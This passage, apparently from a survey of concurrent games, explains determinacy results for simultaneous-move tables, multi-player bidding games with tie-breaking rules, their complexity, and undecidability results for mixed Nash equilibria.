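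Bordais and colleagues extend the result to all Borel objectives by translating winning strategies from one version of the game to the other. In the version where Player 1 announces a row first, Player 2 has a reply to each row. Let R be the set of vertices that these replies lead to from the current vertex. Every row contains a vertex in R, because Player 2's reply to that row leads to one. If we mark the vertices in R as good for Player 2 and the table is determined, some column must contain only vertices in R.

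For example, suppose his replies to the three rows in the table above lead to x, x and y. Column 2 contains only x and y, so he can choose it without waiting for her announcement. Whichever row she chooses, the token moves to a vertex that it could also have reached in the announced version. If he always chooses his column this way, every play of the concurrent game could have occurred under his winning strategy in the announced version, so he wins.

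This requires a winning strategy that does not depend on which rows she announced earlier, and Bordais and colleagues show that one always exists. The translation also preserves the amount of memory a strategy uses, so positional winning strategies in the announced version become positional strategies in the concurrent game. Finite games with chance moves and parity objectives still have positional strategies that achieve the players' values exactly.

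Conversely, for any table that is not determined and any Borel objective that some plays satisfy and others don't, Bordais and colleagues construct an undetermined game with that objective in which every other table is determined. So no larger class of tables guarantees determinacy. A particular game may still be determined even if one of its tables isn't, for instance because every entry in that table is a target vertex.

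### Bidding for the next move

Bidding games are a natural source of determined concurrent games. Before each move, a simultaneous auction decides who moves the token. In discrete bidding, budgets and bids are whole numbers of coins, so ties matter.

Aghajohari and colleagues show with a two-player example that determinacy depends on how the game settles tied auctions. The token can move between v₁ and v₂ or stay where it is, and Player 1 wants it to visit v₁ infinitely often. Each player has one coin. If the first auction is a tie, Player 2 wins all later ties. Otherwise, Player 1 wins them.

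Whoever wins the later ties can win the game by always bidding 0, because the opponent must then pay at least one coin for every move and eventually runs out. So Player 1 wants the first two bids to differ, and Player 2 wants them to be equal. This is matching pennies, so neither player has a winning strategy.

The game is determined if the rule for settling ties does not depend on whether earlier auctions ended in ties. It is also determined if one player holds an advantage and can choose, at each tie, either to win the auction and give the opponent the advantage or to let the opponent win and keep the advantage. If the right to win ties passes to the other player after each tie, the game may be undetermined, even with a reachability objective.

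Avni and Murra extend these games to many players. The highest bidder divides the payment evenly among the others, and a fixed order at each vertex decides who receives any leftover coins. If another fixed order at each vertex breaks ties, the game between any two coalitions is determined. Their proof covers reachability and safety objectives, as well as all objectives that depend only on which vertices the token visits infinitely often.

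An example with four players shows that some condition on ties is necessary. Each player has one coin, and Players 1 and 2 play against Players 3 and 4. There is one auction, and the winner's coalition wins the game. The winner of a tie depends on which players are tied. When two opponents tie, Player 1 beats Player 4, Player 4 beats Player 2, Player 2 beats Player 3, and Player 3 beats Player 1. The table gives the winner of the auction for every combination of bids.

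| Bids of Players 1 and 2 | Players 3 and 4 bid 0, 0 | They bid 0, 1 | They bid 1, 0 | They bid 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Players 1 and 2 would need a row that contains only 1 and 2, and Players 3 and 4 would need a column that contains only 3 and 4. Neither exists, so the game is undetermined.

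A fixed order makes such a cycle impossible. The result of an auction depends only on the highest bid and who wins with it, so each coalition can have one member bid and the others bid 0. Avni and Murra add the possible bids one at a time. Suppose coalition X has a bid that works as long as nobody bids b, and we now allow bids of b.

If X's bid no longer works, coalition Y must have a member j₁ whose winning the auction with b is good for Y. Y can therefore try having j₁ bid b. If X can still stop this, X must have a member i₁ who ranks above j₁ and whose winning with b is good for X. If Y can stop i₁, Y must have a member j₂ who ranks above i₁, and so on. Each player in this sequence ranks above the previous one, so the sequence must end, and the last player's bid works against every bid of the other coalition.

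This argument assumes that the richest members of both coalitions have the same budget. If one coalition can bid more, each of its extra bids has the same result whatever the opponents do, so the bid either settles the auction in that coalition's favour or is useless.

In two-player bidding games, researchers usually look for a threshold, the budget a player needs to win from a given vertex. Avni and Murra show that with more players, a threshold may not exist. For example, suppose Player 1 has 3 coins and must win one of two auctions against Players 2 and 3, with ties going to her.

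- If her opponents have 4 coins each, Player 2 wins the first auction by bidding 4 and pays 2 coins to each of the others. Player 1 now has 5 coins and Player 3 has 6, so Player 3 wins the second auction.
- If Player 2 has 8 coins and Player 3 has none, Player 2 can again win the first auction with 4 coins. But then Player 1 has 5 coins, Player 2 has 4 and Player 3 has 2, so Player 1 wins the second auction.

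Her opponents have 8 coins in total in both cases, but they win only if the coins are evenly divided. The proof of determinacy does not need a threshold, because it covers each distribution of coins separately.

Because the coalition games are determined, the threat strategies for bidding games described earlier give a pure Nash equilibrium for every kind of objective the theorem covers. It is not known whether an equilibrium always exists when players want high long-run average payoffs, although games between two coalitions with such payoffs have a value.

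Determinacy also gives an algorithm for finding which coalition wins, since we can solve a turn-based game on the configurations, each consisting of a vertex and a distribution of coins. But there may be very many configurations. For example, ten players can divide 20 coins in 10,015,005 ways.

Avni and Murra prove that deciding which coalition wins is PSPACE-hard for reachability objectives, even if the total number of coins is given in unary. With two players, the problem is in both NP and coNP, even if the budgets are given in binary.

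The proof uses coins to store truth values. Two players represent each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", and a third player decides which of them receives a coin. If the variable is existential, this third player belongs to the coalition that wants the formula to be true. If it is universal, the third player belongs to the opposing coalition. The opponents then choose a clause, and the coalition that wants the formula to be true can win the auction there only if a player who represents one of the clause's literals holds a coin.

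One application is a controller with several goals. Each goal gets its own component and budget, and the components bid for the right to choose the next move. If every component can win its coalition game from the same initial budgets, running their strategies together achieves all the goals. If one goal changes, the designer may have to replace only that goal's component.

### Mixed strategies

Neither method extends to mixed strategies in general. The suspect game detects a deviation when the token reaches a vertex that the agreed moves could not have led to. If players randomise, an unexpected vertex may result from chance. Determined tables avoid randomisation by giving one side a pure move that works against every reply, but neither player has such a move in matching pennies.

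*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) considers games without chance moves in which players want high long-run average payoffs and can see each other's moves. The constrained existence problem, which is to decide whether there is a Nash equilibrium that keeps each player's payoff between given lower and upper limits, is NP-complete for pure strategies and undecidable for mixed strategies. If the players may only use memoryless strategies, it can be decided in polynomial space.

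The problem for mixed strategies is undecidable even in turn-based games where players receive payoffs only at vertices that the token never leaves. As in games with chance moves, the difficulty is that some equilibria require players to randomise with exact probabilities. A lack of determinacy cannot be the reason, because the threshold games between one player and the others are determined in these turn-based games.

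Bouyer, Markey and Stan (2014), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Terminal-Reward Games*, prove that no algorithm can decide whether a simultaneous-move game with three players who want to reach targets has an equilibrium in which a particular player gets the highest possible payoff. The proof for turn-based games needed 14 players and payoffs other than 0 and 1. If simultaneous-move games can have arbitrary payoffs at their final vertices, even the existence of an equilibrium is undecidable.

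These results depend on players being able to keep a game going forever while they try to improve their payoffs. *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016) therefore weakens the definition of equilibrium by assuming that a deviating player cannot control her moves precisely. Equilibria in this weaker sense always exist.
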